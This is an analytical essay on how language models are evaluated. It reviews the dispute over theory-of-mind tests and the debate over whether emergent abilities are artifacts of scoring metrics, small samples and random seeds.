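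They suggest using random rewards to probe for abilities that a model has but does not fully use. So far the probe would be erratic, since a single run could easily show no gain, or a loss, in a model that another seed would have taken past 60%. Ordinary scores can also mislead. Two copies of OLMo 2 each solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before further training, but with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other 55%.

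## Theory of mind in language models

Social abilities are harder to define than mathematical ones. People may disagree about whether a model solved a mathematics problem or remembered the answer, but they agree on what a solution is. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (February 2023), Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a language model already in public use could work out what other people believe. Critics first disputed the scores and later questioned whether such scores could establish the ability at all.

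Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people, and to use these to predict what they will do. The usual test in children is the false-belief task, a story about somebody who is mistaken. In one example, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. John comes home and wants to play with the cat. Very young children tend to say that he will look in the box, because that is where the cat is. Older children say the basket, because they can separate what John knows from what they know.

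### A score to match nine-year-olds

Kosinski suspected that models had seen the famous stories in training, so he had research assistants who did not know his hypothesis write 40 new ones. Half followed the pattern of the cat story, which psychologists call an unexpected transfer. The other half were about unexpected contents. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside.

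The model had to complete three unfinished sentences for each story. For the popcorn story, the first was about what Sam sees when she opens the bag. The second began "She believes that the bag is full of". The third tested the same belief indirectly, by saying that she is delighted to have found the bag and asking the model to fill in what she loves eating. Each story also had a reversed version, in this case a bag of chocolate labelled "popcorn". A model solved a task only if it got all six answers right, which would happen once in 64 tries if it guessed between the two words.

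The oldest models solved almost none of the tasks. text-davinci-002 solved 70% of them. Its successor, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in November 2022, solved all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks, or 93% overall. Kosinski compared these two scores to those of seven-year-olds and nine-year-olds, respectively. He used "spontaneously emerged" to mean that nobody had designed the ability and that it was a by-product of learning language.

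Kosinski shuffled the words of two stories 10,000 times each to test whether davinci-003 was just counting words. It gave the right pattern of answers to 3% of one set and 11% of the other, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, so it was not. This check would miss a model that followed the rule "if somebody leaves and the thing moves, name the first place", which gives the right belief in every transfer story and every reversed one without any notion of what a belief is. Kosinski did test for something like this rule in the cat story, by adding a move that John watches. The probability that John would look in the basket fell to 10%, as it should.

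He thought the result meant either that something like theory of mind had appeared in the model, or that language contains unknown regularities that let a reader solve these tasks without theory of mind. If the second explanation was right, he argued, psychologists would have to re-examine decades of research and ask whether people use the same regularities.

### Eight altered stories

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, changed the popcorn story and the cat story in four ways each. Each change removed the character's reason for the mistaken belief. He gave the stories to davinci-003 in the same way as before. The table shows how the model completed the sentences that were directly about what the character believes or thinks.

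| Label | Change to the story | Model's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| 1B | Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
| 1C | A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| 1D | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| 2A | Both of the cat's containers are transparent | First container | 94% |
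| 2B | The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | First container | 97% |
| 2C | Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | First container | 97% |
| 2D | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | First container | 99% |

All eight answers were wrong. The model did slightly better on the indirect sentences. With the transparent bag, it wrote that Sam loves eating popcorn, with a probability of 58%. An earlier version of the paper had reported "chocolate" here too, a difference Ullman traced to an accidental double space in his prompt.

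Ullman argues that a few failures like these should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions such as 3 × 7 correctly and then fails on 213 × 261. Nobody would call it 99% successful at multiplication, since the failure suggests that it has memorised a table and has no general method. He also advises researchers to start by presuming that a model lacks theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none.

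His paper does not establish how often davinci-003 failed, because he altered only two stories and did not list every variation he tried. In a revision of his own paper, *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski objected that failing a handful of tasks does not prove that a model can solve no others. He added that a failure can have an irrelevant cause, and that a model that gets the transparent bag wrong may not understand transparency. That is a fair point about 1A and 2A, but it does not explain why the model got the phone call wrong, or Mark's belief about a cat that Mark had moved himself.

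### Sixteen right answers

The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published Kosinski's study in November 2024. Earlier versions of the title had used "may have" and then "might have", but the published title, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, contained no claim. Each task had included reversed stories from the start, and now also had three true-belief controls, which are nearly identical stories in which the character is not mistaken. In the controls for the cat story, John watches Mark move the cat, or Mark phones to tell him about it afterwards, or Mark takes the cat out, plays with it and puts it back in the basket.

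Each task had eight scenarios, made up of the original story, three controls and reversed versions of all four. Each scenario came with two questions, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task. Of the 40 tasks, davinci-003 solved 20% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%.

Kosinski's later paper gives davinci-003's original score as 90%. Revising the stories at the request of the journal's reviewers lowered the score to 60%, and adding the controls lowered it to 20%. The same two changes lowered GPT-4's score from 95% to 75%. Kosinski takes the contrast as a sign that GPT-4's answers are robust, while davinci-003 may have relied on superficial patterns.

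The drop in davinci-003's score from 60% to 20% could be due to having more chances to fail, rather than any special weakness on true beliefs. The 60% was for a false-belief story and its reversal, and the controls add three more such pairs. If every pair were equally hard, and mistakes on one pair were independent of mistakes on the others, a model that passes 60% of pairs would pass all four 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time, which is less than davinci-003's 20%. The same calculation for GPT-4, starting from 95%, gives 81%, close to its actual 75%. Separate scores for each kind of control would be better evidence of a trick than the combined score. Ullman's results suggest more than random error, since a model that erred at random would not give the wrong container a probability of 97% or more in three stories out of four.

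The comparison with children also changed. In February 2023, a score of 93% matched nine-year-olds, but by August, when Kosinski was using a different source for the children's results, 90% matched seven-year-olds. In the published paper, GPT-4's 75% matched six-year-olds. These ages mean little because studies of children do not usually require 16 right answers in a row, and the stricter rule makes the models look younger.

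The new tests thus greatly weakened the claim about davinci-003. A model that solves one task in five under such a strict rule evidently has some ability to handle stories about beliefs, but it is less dependable than a nine-year-old. GPT-4's result, meanwhile, made the refutation out of date. Ullman had expected this, and compared testing language models to the Greek punishment of filling a leaking basin, because a new model always arrives by the time somebody has tested the last one. He had also worried that publishing his alterations would help future models pass them. Training on published stories may explain some of GPT-4's success on the false-belief stories, which had been online since February. That explanation fits the controls less well, because Kosinski added them in a revision after that version of GPT-4 had come out.

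As with the forecasting bot, a later model's success does not make the original report correct.

### When a bias looks like insight

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) went beyond false beliefs and compared two families of models, GPT and Meta's LLaMA2, with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did badly on faux pas, in which somebody says something hurtful without realising it. LLaMA2 outperformed people only on faux pas.

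The ordinary faux pas scores overstated LLaMA2's ability and understated GPT's. Recognising a faux pas requires seeing that the speaker did not know something, so a model biased towards answering that the speaker didn't know can score well without following the story. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, LLaMA2's advantage proved illusory, probably because of this bias. GPT scored low because it avoided committing to a conclusion, not because it failed to draw the inference.

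Shapira and colleagues (2024) tested models on a wide range of tasks and found that they failed on examples written to trip them up, which suggested that shallow rules of thumb explained their successes. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) reported more favourable results on longer chains of belief, such as what one person thinks another believes a third knows. Five models and a group of adults answered a new set of handwritten questions. GPT-4 matched the adults overall and outperformed them on chains of six mental states.

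A long chain of nested mental states is hard for people partly because they have to hold it in memory, whereas a model can refer back to every word of the prompt. GPT-4 may therefore have beaten adults at the sixth level because it keeps track of grammar better. The result is still real evidence of what GPT-4 can do, and the questions were new.

Trott and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to study how people perform on the false-belief task. As *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains, they measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each possible answer, given only the words of the story. If these probabilities fully accounted for people's answers, people could in principle learn to pass the task from language alone. They would need something more if the character's knowledge had a further effect on their answers. GPT-3's probabilities did not fully match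 or explain the human answers. This bears on Kosinski's dilemma because it suggests that regularities in language were not enough, at least for a model of GPT-3's generation, to answer as people do.

### New alterations for reasoning models

By 2026, any current model's training data could have included both Kosinski's stories and Ullman's alterations. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn therefore wrote new stories on the same principles and tested four reasoning models on them. They also tested one of the models, Anthropic's Claude, with reasoning switched off.

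An answer earned one point if it and its reasoning were both right, and half a point if it came close or the model corrected itself. The table shows the total points for the alterations with reported scores.

| Model | 1A to 1D and 2C (out of 10) | 2A and 2B (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 |

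Models that had never seen these stories passed most of the altered versions that davinci-003 had failed. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. It changed its answer when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that models already had most of what they needed, and that reasoning makes them answer correctly more reliably. With ten questions, the difference between scores of 7 and 10 is suggestive at best.

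The questions in 2A and 2B are doubtful, so the zeros may not show a limit on what these models can do. In 2B, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase and goes out. Adu returns and enters the room, and the story ends by saying that he does not know what happened while he was away. The model has to say where Adu will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. The researchers expected "the suitcase", because a flower on top of a suitcase is in plain sight.

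Ullman's version of 2B included a sentence in which John looks around the room, but the new version omits it, so there is no indication that Adu has looked. If Adu "will look for" the flower, he has presumably not spotted it yet, and he would still expect it on the chest when he opens the door. The closing remark about what he does not know also suggests that he holds a mistaken belief. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models failed because the task requires picturing the room, but they did not give the questions to human readers, so it is unclear how many people would say "the suitcase".

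Claude's summary of its reasoning partly supports the harsher view. It called the story a classic false-belief task and listed every move of the flower, but didn't address whether Adu could see the flower. A careful reader who chose the chest would at least have raised that question. A better test would use a story in which Adu looks at both the chest and the suitcase, and would also give that story to people. davinci-003 kept failing Ullman's transparent-container story even when John looked carefully around the room, but that is weak evidence about models released two or three years later.

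Some of the other lost points also come from weak questions. GPT-5 scored zero on a question about which way a driver who cannot read would turn at a road sign for Leiden and Amsterdam. The story gives no way of knowing. In another, a friend has told Jake that a shoebox holds toys. The text then states that Jake is delighted to find the box, and the model has to judge whether this is true or false. R1 went back and forth between what Jake ought to feel and what he felt according to the text.

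Larger benchmarks give a stronger reason for doubt. De Haan and colleagues reprint results for ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of stories like the one about the cat, with separate scores for characters who are mistaken and those who are not. o3-mini is an OpenAI reasoning model that can run at three levels of effort.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
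| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's score on false beliefs rose to nearly perfect, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell by more than half, so its average hardly changed. The model had become more inclined to treat characters as mistaken without getting better at telling which ones were. Testing only false-belief stories would have made it look as if more reasoning brought out a hidden ability. Another OpenAI model, o1, did not follow this pattern. Its accuracy on true beliefs rose from 37% to 49% with more effort, though it remained far below GPT-4o's.

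### Whether passing the test shows the ability

Ullman returned to the subject with two colleagues. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Suppose a person sees an action A and infers a mental state M by some mental process f, while a model sees the same action and infers M′ by a process f′:

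M = f(A) and M′ = f′(A)

In the first sense, a model has theory of mind if it gives the same answers as people. In the second, it must also reach them in the same way. A still narrower sense requires that this process be a theory, meaning an internal account of how beliefs and desires cause actions, which the model uses to work backwards from an action to the belief behind it. Most favourable studies test the first sense, while most critical ones change the stories to test the second, so both groups can be right.

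Hu, Sosa and Ullman use the mirror test to show why the first meaning may not be enough. In this test, an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If it touches its own forehead, researchers conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could build a robot that raises its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not have to mean either that it recognises itself or that the test is worthless for children.

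In principle, this answers Kosinski's dilemma. A false-belief task is useful with children because psychologists know a good deal about them, including that a child who passes has not read thousands of similar stories. The same score means less from a system with a different history. But the robot example makes the case look easier than it is, because everybody knows the one rule the robot follows. No comparably simple rule explains how GPT-4 answered all 16 questions correctly on three-quarters of the tasks.

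A chatbot that accurately predicts a person's mistaken beliefs can exploit them whether it reasons about beliefs or relies on memorised patterns. The difference matters when a tester wants to predict how the model will behave in situations the test did not include. A model that relies on memorised patterns may fail when the details change, and Ullman altered the test stories to look for such failures.

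In July 2025 PNAS published *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter by Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) about Kosinski's study. They ask researchers to be as cautious about language models as they are about animals, preferring a simple explanation such as learned association until they have ruled it out. They think developers probably trained newer models on theory-of-mind tasks, because scores rose so suddenly. The rise is weak evidence of this, since the newer models differed from the older ones in many other ways. Their proposed check, using a transparent container, is better because a model trained on the usual pattern should still infer a false belief.

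The results from de Haan and colleagues on this check were mixed. Reasoning models almost always recognised that Jake could see into a transparent shoebox (1A), but nearly always failed when the object moved between transparent containers (2A), a story with the flaws described above. Kosinski had already answered part of the letter's argument. He maintained that earlier exposure to stories about mistaken people is no objection, because children also seem to develop theory of mind through such stories and situations.

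Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tried to test directly whether GPT-4o has an internal theory of mind. In their first set of stories, a character chooses between a nearby box and a basket about 50 steps away, and each may hold apples, oranges or both. The researchers ran all 243 combinations of the character's preferences, the character's beliefs and the containers' contents. GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a simple formula for human reasoning that weighs beliefs, desires and effort.

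The researchers then replaced the containers with films at a festival, one starting in 5 minutes and one in 90. A model with a general theory of mind should treat the two sets of stories alike. GPT-4o's predictions for the fruit stories correlated only moderately (0.48) with its predictions for the film stories. The correlation was 0.78 for inferences about what the character believed, but 0.18 for inferences about what the character liked.

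The two sets are not quite equivalent. Somebody who likes apples and dislikes oranges can take just the apple from a box that contains both, but a viewer who likes action and dislikes romance cannot watch only the action half of an action romance, and might sensibly wait for the later film. The researchers used the same formula as the standard for both cases. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from reasonable answers by GPT-4o, although this would not obviously explain a correlation as low as 0.18.

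*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, by Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (August 2026), replaces stories with games in which the player must act on a guess about the opponent. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses 150 times between working and shirking, while a computer opponent decides whether to inspect. The opponent adapts to what the player seems to expect. GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points per round, not significantly different from the scores of the 67 human players. GPT-4.1 earned 18.5, but 27.8 when prompted to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own.

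The prompt may have brought out a hidden ability in GPT-4.1, whose predictions were better than chance. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 14.2 points to 22.4, but Gemini predicted the opponent's move less accurately than chance. A model from DeepSeek also earned much more with the prompt while predicting no better than chance. Higher earnings in this game therefore don't prove that a model understands its opponent. Players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, which may partly explain the higher earnings.

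Sohail and colleagues therefore also compared each player's sequence of choices with several mathematical models of how a player might think. In one, the player learns only from past rewards. In another, which fitted the human players best, the player also anticipates how their own choices will influence the opponent's behaviour. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of three levels of sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning to the opponent and did better than people. The conditions favoured it, since people had three seconds per move and had to remember the earlier rounds, while the language models received the game's history in the prompt.

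## Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

Kosinski counted a task as solved only if the model got every answer in it right. Under such a rule, a model's score can stay near zero for a long time while the model improves, then climb quickly. In 2023 three researchers at Stanford University argued that scoring rules of this kind explain a much larger group of claims about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow.

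An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Researchers who use the term usually add that the ability appears suddenly and unpredictably. Claims of emergence compare different models, unlike claims of post-release discoveries, but the two are used similarly in arguments about safety. If abilities appear unpredictably, a test that finds no dangerous abilities in today's model is weak evidence that the next model will lack them, even if it is only somewhat larger.

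### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected results from five families of models. It measured a model's size by its number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or by the computation used to train it. As the models grew, scores on dozens of tasks stayed at the level of random guessing and then rose well above it. The table shows the size at which some of these abilities appeared. LaMDA and PaLM are both Google models.

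| Ability | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Doing better on mathematics problems with a chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

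The last row is the best example of a failed prediction. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on this test when given one solved example. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause and suggested trying a different one. PaLM later passed the test with the same basic design and about three times as many parameters.

The claim has three parts: large models can do things that small ones cannot, the change is sudden, and nobody could have predicted it from the small models. The paper's formal definition covers only the first part. The second is based on the shape of the curves. Wei and colleagues present the third as a consequence of the first, but it follows only if the small models' results show no sign of improvement.

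"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" acknowledged that the same ability can appear at different sizes in different models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. PaLM's better training data may explain the difference.

### From single tokens to whole answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), accepted the published scores but disputed what they meant. Their argument starts from a well-established regularity. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and it falls smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters, they write

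loss = (N/c)ᵅ

where c and α are constants and α is negative, so a larger N gives a smaller loss. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Therefore

p = exp(−loss)

and p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and the marker accepts it only if all of them are right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of a correct answer is about

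pᴸ

while the average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). For answers of five tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Between the first and second rows, the model gets 1.5 more tokens right per answer, but its score, which counts correct answers, barely changes. Between the second and third rows, it again gets 1.5 more tokens right, and the score rises by 30 points. This jump is a metric artifact, meaning that it comes from how answers are scored rather than from a change in what the model does.

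Gaps in size between the available models make such a curve look steeper. In March 2023 OpenAI offered GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so a gradual rise between those two sizes looks like a single jump.

Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the answer is usually a single letter. The model scores a point only if it assigns the highest probability to the correct option. Raising that probability from 20% to 30% gains nothing if another option has 35%, but a small further rise then earns the full point. This explains a jump on one question, but on a test with hundreds of questions, the correct option would normally overtake the others at a different model size for each question, and the average score would rise gradually. The explanation is therefore weaker for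 multiple choice than for arithmetic, unless the correct option becomes the most probable at about the same model size on many questions.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When only a perfect answer counted, performance on problems with four- or five-digit answers jumped as model size increased. The researchers then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer. By this measure, performance improved steadily with size. Since the answers were the same, the jump must have come from the scoring method.

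In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. For example, the sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but has an edit distance of only one. This matters less here, because the dispute is about whether the models were gradually getting more digits right. A more serious problem is that four models are too few to tell a smooth curve from one with a bend in it. Berti and colleagues also note that the paper they criticize offers no statistical test of how well its formula matches the data.

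For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues examined published BIG-Bench results. If jumps came from the models, they should appear under every reasonable metric. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had marked by hand, the jumps appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, and two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the jumps. One gives credit only for an exact match with the expected text, and the other only if the correct option ranks first. The 92% figure is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used these two metrics. If most tasks used one of them, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause.

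They also searched for jumps with a formula that divides the total rise in a score by the typical step from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed signs of emergence. According to Berti and colleagues, a case counted only if the result was above 100, which is very strict. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

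BIG-Bench also offers many chances for a jump to occur by luck. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, there are up to 88,000 combinations to search.

In the third test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. One set of small networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a chosen limit, the ability to rebuild photographs seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar effect by requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake. These experiments show that a metric can create the appearance of emergence, but not that it did so in any particular language task.

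### Small models with a score above zero

If the formula is correct, small models should sometimes get a whole answer right even though their published scores are near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems and found that every GPT-3 model, including the smallest, scored above chance on both tasks. The smaller models already had some of the ability, but the original tests had too few problems to detect it.

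A test with n questions cannot record a success rate between zero and 1/n. For example, a model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability 0.2 solves about one problem in 3,000. That is 32 times better than writing down random digits, but the model would score zero on a 100-problem test 97% of the time. Small abilities are also hard to detect on multiple-choice tests. With 100 questions and four options each, guessing scores 25% on average, with a standard error of more than 4 points, so a model with a true score of 28% is hard to distinguish from one that guesses. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues analysed in detail had only 32 questions.

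If the metric explanation is right, abilities are less likely to appear without warning, which removes one reason to distrust tests that find no ability. But it also means that some small models scored zero on tasks they could occasionally do, which is another reason for distrust. These abilities were literally hidden, but they were very weak. A model that solves one sum in 3,000 is useless as a calculator. Low success rates matter more when a failed attempt has little consequence and success is easy to recognise, because someone who can check each result automatically can keep trying.

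One remedy is to count successes in very large samples. Berti and colleagues describe a metric called PassUntil, which samples answers until one is right and estimates the success rate from the number of attempts. Its developers used it to predict the performance of larger models from smaller ones, but only up to 2.4 billion parameters.

Berti and colleagues are not persuaded that the extra test problems made the jumps disappear. The graph that shows the small models above zero has a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 1% to 10% takes up as much space as one from 10% to 100%. For the longer answers, accuracy still rose from below 10% to nearly 100% between the middle-sized models and the largest. A logarithmic axis is reasonable for checking a formula like pᴸ, but it hides the size of the change a user would notice.

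### What the first paper had already checked

Researchers already suspected before 2023 that the choice of metric could make abilities appear to emerge suddenly. The BIG-Bench team had seen jumps disappear under smoother measures, and Wei and colleagues had tested the idea in an appendix to their 2022 paper. They looked at six tasks on which LaMDA seemed to gain an ability suddenly. On all six, the loss on the correct answers was already falling in the smaller models while their accuracy was still near chance, which is evidence that the small models were improving.

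The same appendix gives two reasons to doubt that the choice of metric fully explains the jumps. On three tasks that required a written answer, performance still jumped under every BIG-Bench metric that gives partial credit. On the written tasks examined for loss, the loss curve bent at about the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because one of the partial-credit metrics was BLEU, and a jump under BLEU could also be a metric artifact. BLEU, a standard measure for translations, counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words match a reference text. It multiplies the results together, so a text without a matching run of four words can score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even a perfect three-word translation scores zero for this reason, and their simulations show that a small rise in errors makes the score drop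 sharply. The bend in the loss is harder to explain as an artifact, because loss reflects every small improvement.

### When the smoother measure tests something else

A curve can also be smooth because it no longer measures the ability in question. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues compared the probabilities that LaMDA models gave to correct and incorrect answers. As the models grew, the two probabilities at first changed together. The models were getting better at predicting what an answer looks like, but not at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities diverged only at a certain model size, where accuracy also rose.

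In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection to the Brier score, which measures the squared error of probability forecasts. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's jumps disappeared when they used this score. Suppose a test has four options per question, each correct equally often. A model that always puts 100% on option A has an average score of 1.5, if the squared errors on all four options are added up. A model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75, which is much better because lower scores mean less error, but neither model has learned anything about the questions. Smaller models' Brier scores may therefore improve simply because the models become less overconfident.

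Du and colleagues calculated that only the largest LaMDA model scored better on the rescored tasks than it would have by giving every option equal probability. If they are right, an ability appeared only in the largest model, even though the curves are smooth. Their calculation assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the score by the number of options. They inferred this from one value that would otherwise be implausibly low.

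### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues also trained three models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks at regular points during training. When they plotted each score against the model's loss at that point rather than against its size, results from all three models fell on the same curve. A small model that had trained for long enough did as well as a larger one with the same loss.

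On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K. On MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers repeated the analysis with the Brier score and with the probability of the correct option. On both measures, the models did no better than guessing before the loss reached that threshold.

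This is good evidence that some test scores really do stay flat at first, at least for multiple choice. Du and colleagues report no continuous measure for GSM8K, which requires an exact number after several steps of reasoning, so a formula like pᴸ may explain the flat part of that curve. Their result also differs from the usual picture of emergence because scores climbed gradually beyond the threshold instead of jumping. A forecaster who had only the flat part of the curve would still have failed to predict the climb.

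A model's MMLU score may also jump because the model has learned the multiple-choice format rather than the subjects. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that explains jumps on this benchmark in this way. A model that knows some history but not how to answer with a letter will score at chance, even on a continuous measure, because it spreads its probability over the letters without regard to the question. Once it learned the format, its score would rise suddenly without a sudden gain in knowledge of history.

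Loss does not always predict ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers further trained two copies of a Llama 2 model, one on text in a new language alone and the other with 20% English mixed in. The copies ended up predicting the new language equally well, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. For Basque, one copy's accuracy jumped by eight points within 2,000 steps of training, while the other's showed no such jump. Du and colleagues used the same training text for all their models, and they warn that losses on different texts are not comparable.

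### The luck of a training run

Almost every graph of emergence shows one model per size, because training a large model is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size, differing only in their random seed. They trained the models from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked for longer numbers, others failed almost completely, and few were in between. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

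An invented example shows how this can produce a jump. Suppose successful models score 90%, failed ones score zero, and the chance of success at four sizes is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95%. The average score over many models rises steadily, from 9% to 36%, 63% and about 86%. But a researcher who trains one model per size may well get 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, and report that the ability emerged at the third size. With other seeds, it could have appeared earlier or later. In the actual experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that performance rose almost in a straight line with some seeds and jumped with others.

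Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, and the models still formed two groups, so the split did not depend on all-or-nothing marking. In the addition task, no model with two layers succeeded on the longer numbers, but some with three layers did, well below the size at which success became the usual outcome. The task therefore had a real minimum model size, which was smaller than the size at which a typical run would have shown a jump.

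To get closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomly reset part of its final layers, and trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU practice questions. They trained 80 copies on each mixture. With 5% practice questions, most copies scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, one group stayed near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every copy scored around or above that level. Every copy of a Qwen model three times as large reached it with only 10%. The groups were again visible in the loss. But they differed mostly in whether they followed the format, so this experiment provides little evidence about harder abilities. Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a frontier model to see whether the same thing happens.

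If the pattern does hold for large models, testing one small model is not enough to show that an ability is "absent" at that size, as the definition of emergence requires. Another model of the same size could have had the ability.

### Jumps during training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to find when an ability appears. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers have published copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model was given the numbers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and had to produce 9 next.

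The correct answer was a single token, so the formula pᴸ cannot produce a jump here. Yet the probability of the right token stayed very low for much of the training and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. The timing of this rise varied from seed to seed. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

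The jump coincided with a change in the models' attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. Before the jump, two of the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the place in the first sequence that had to be copied. To test whether this caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the version saved just before it. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could.

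Progress can also be hard to see when the probability is low. A rise from 0.01% to 1% greatly reduces the loss but is invisible on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%, so part of the improvement before the jump may have been gradual. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers trained a small model to compute 16 output digits, each determined by three of 16 input digits. The loss itself stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply, each time because the model had learned which inputs determined one of the outputs. When the researchers steered the model's attention towards the correct inputs from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

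These results expose a gap in the 2023 derivation, which starts from a smooth curve of average loss over a huge variety of text. That average can fall smoothly even if a model learns each skill suddenly, as long as it learns different skills at different times. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a theory of this kind and call it very interesting. They also say that some abilities might really appear abruptly, and that their paper does not claim otherwise.

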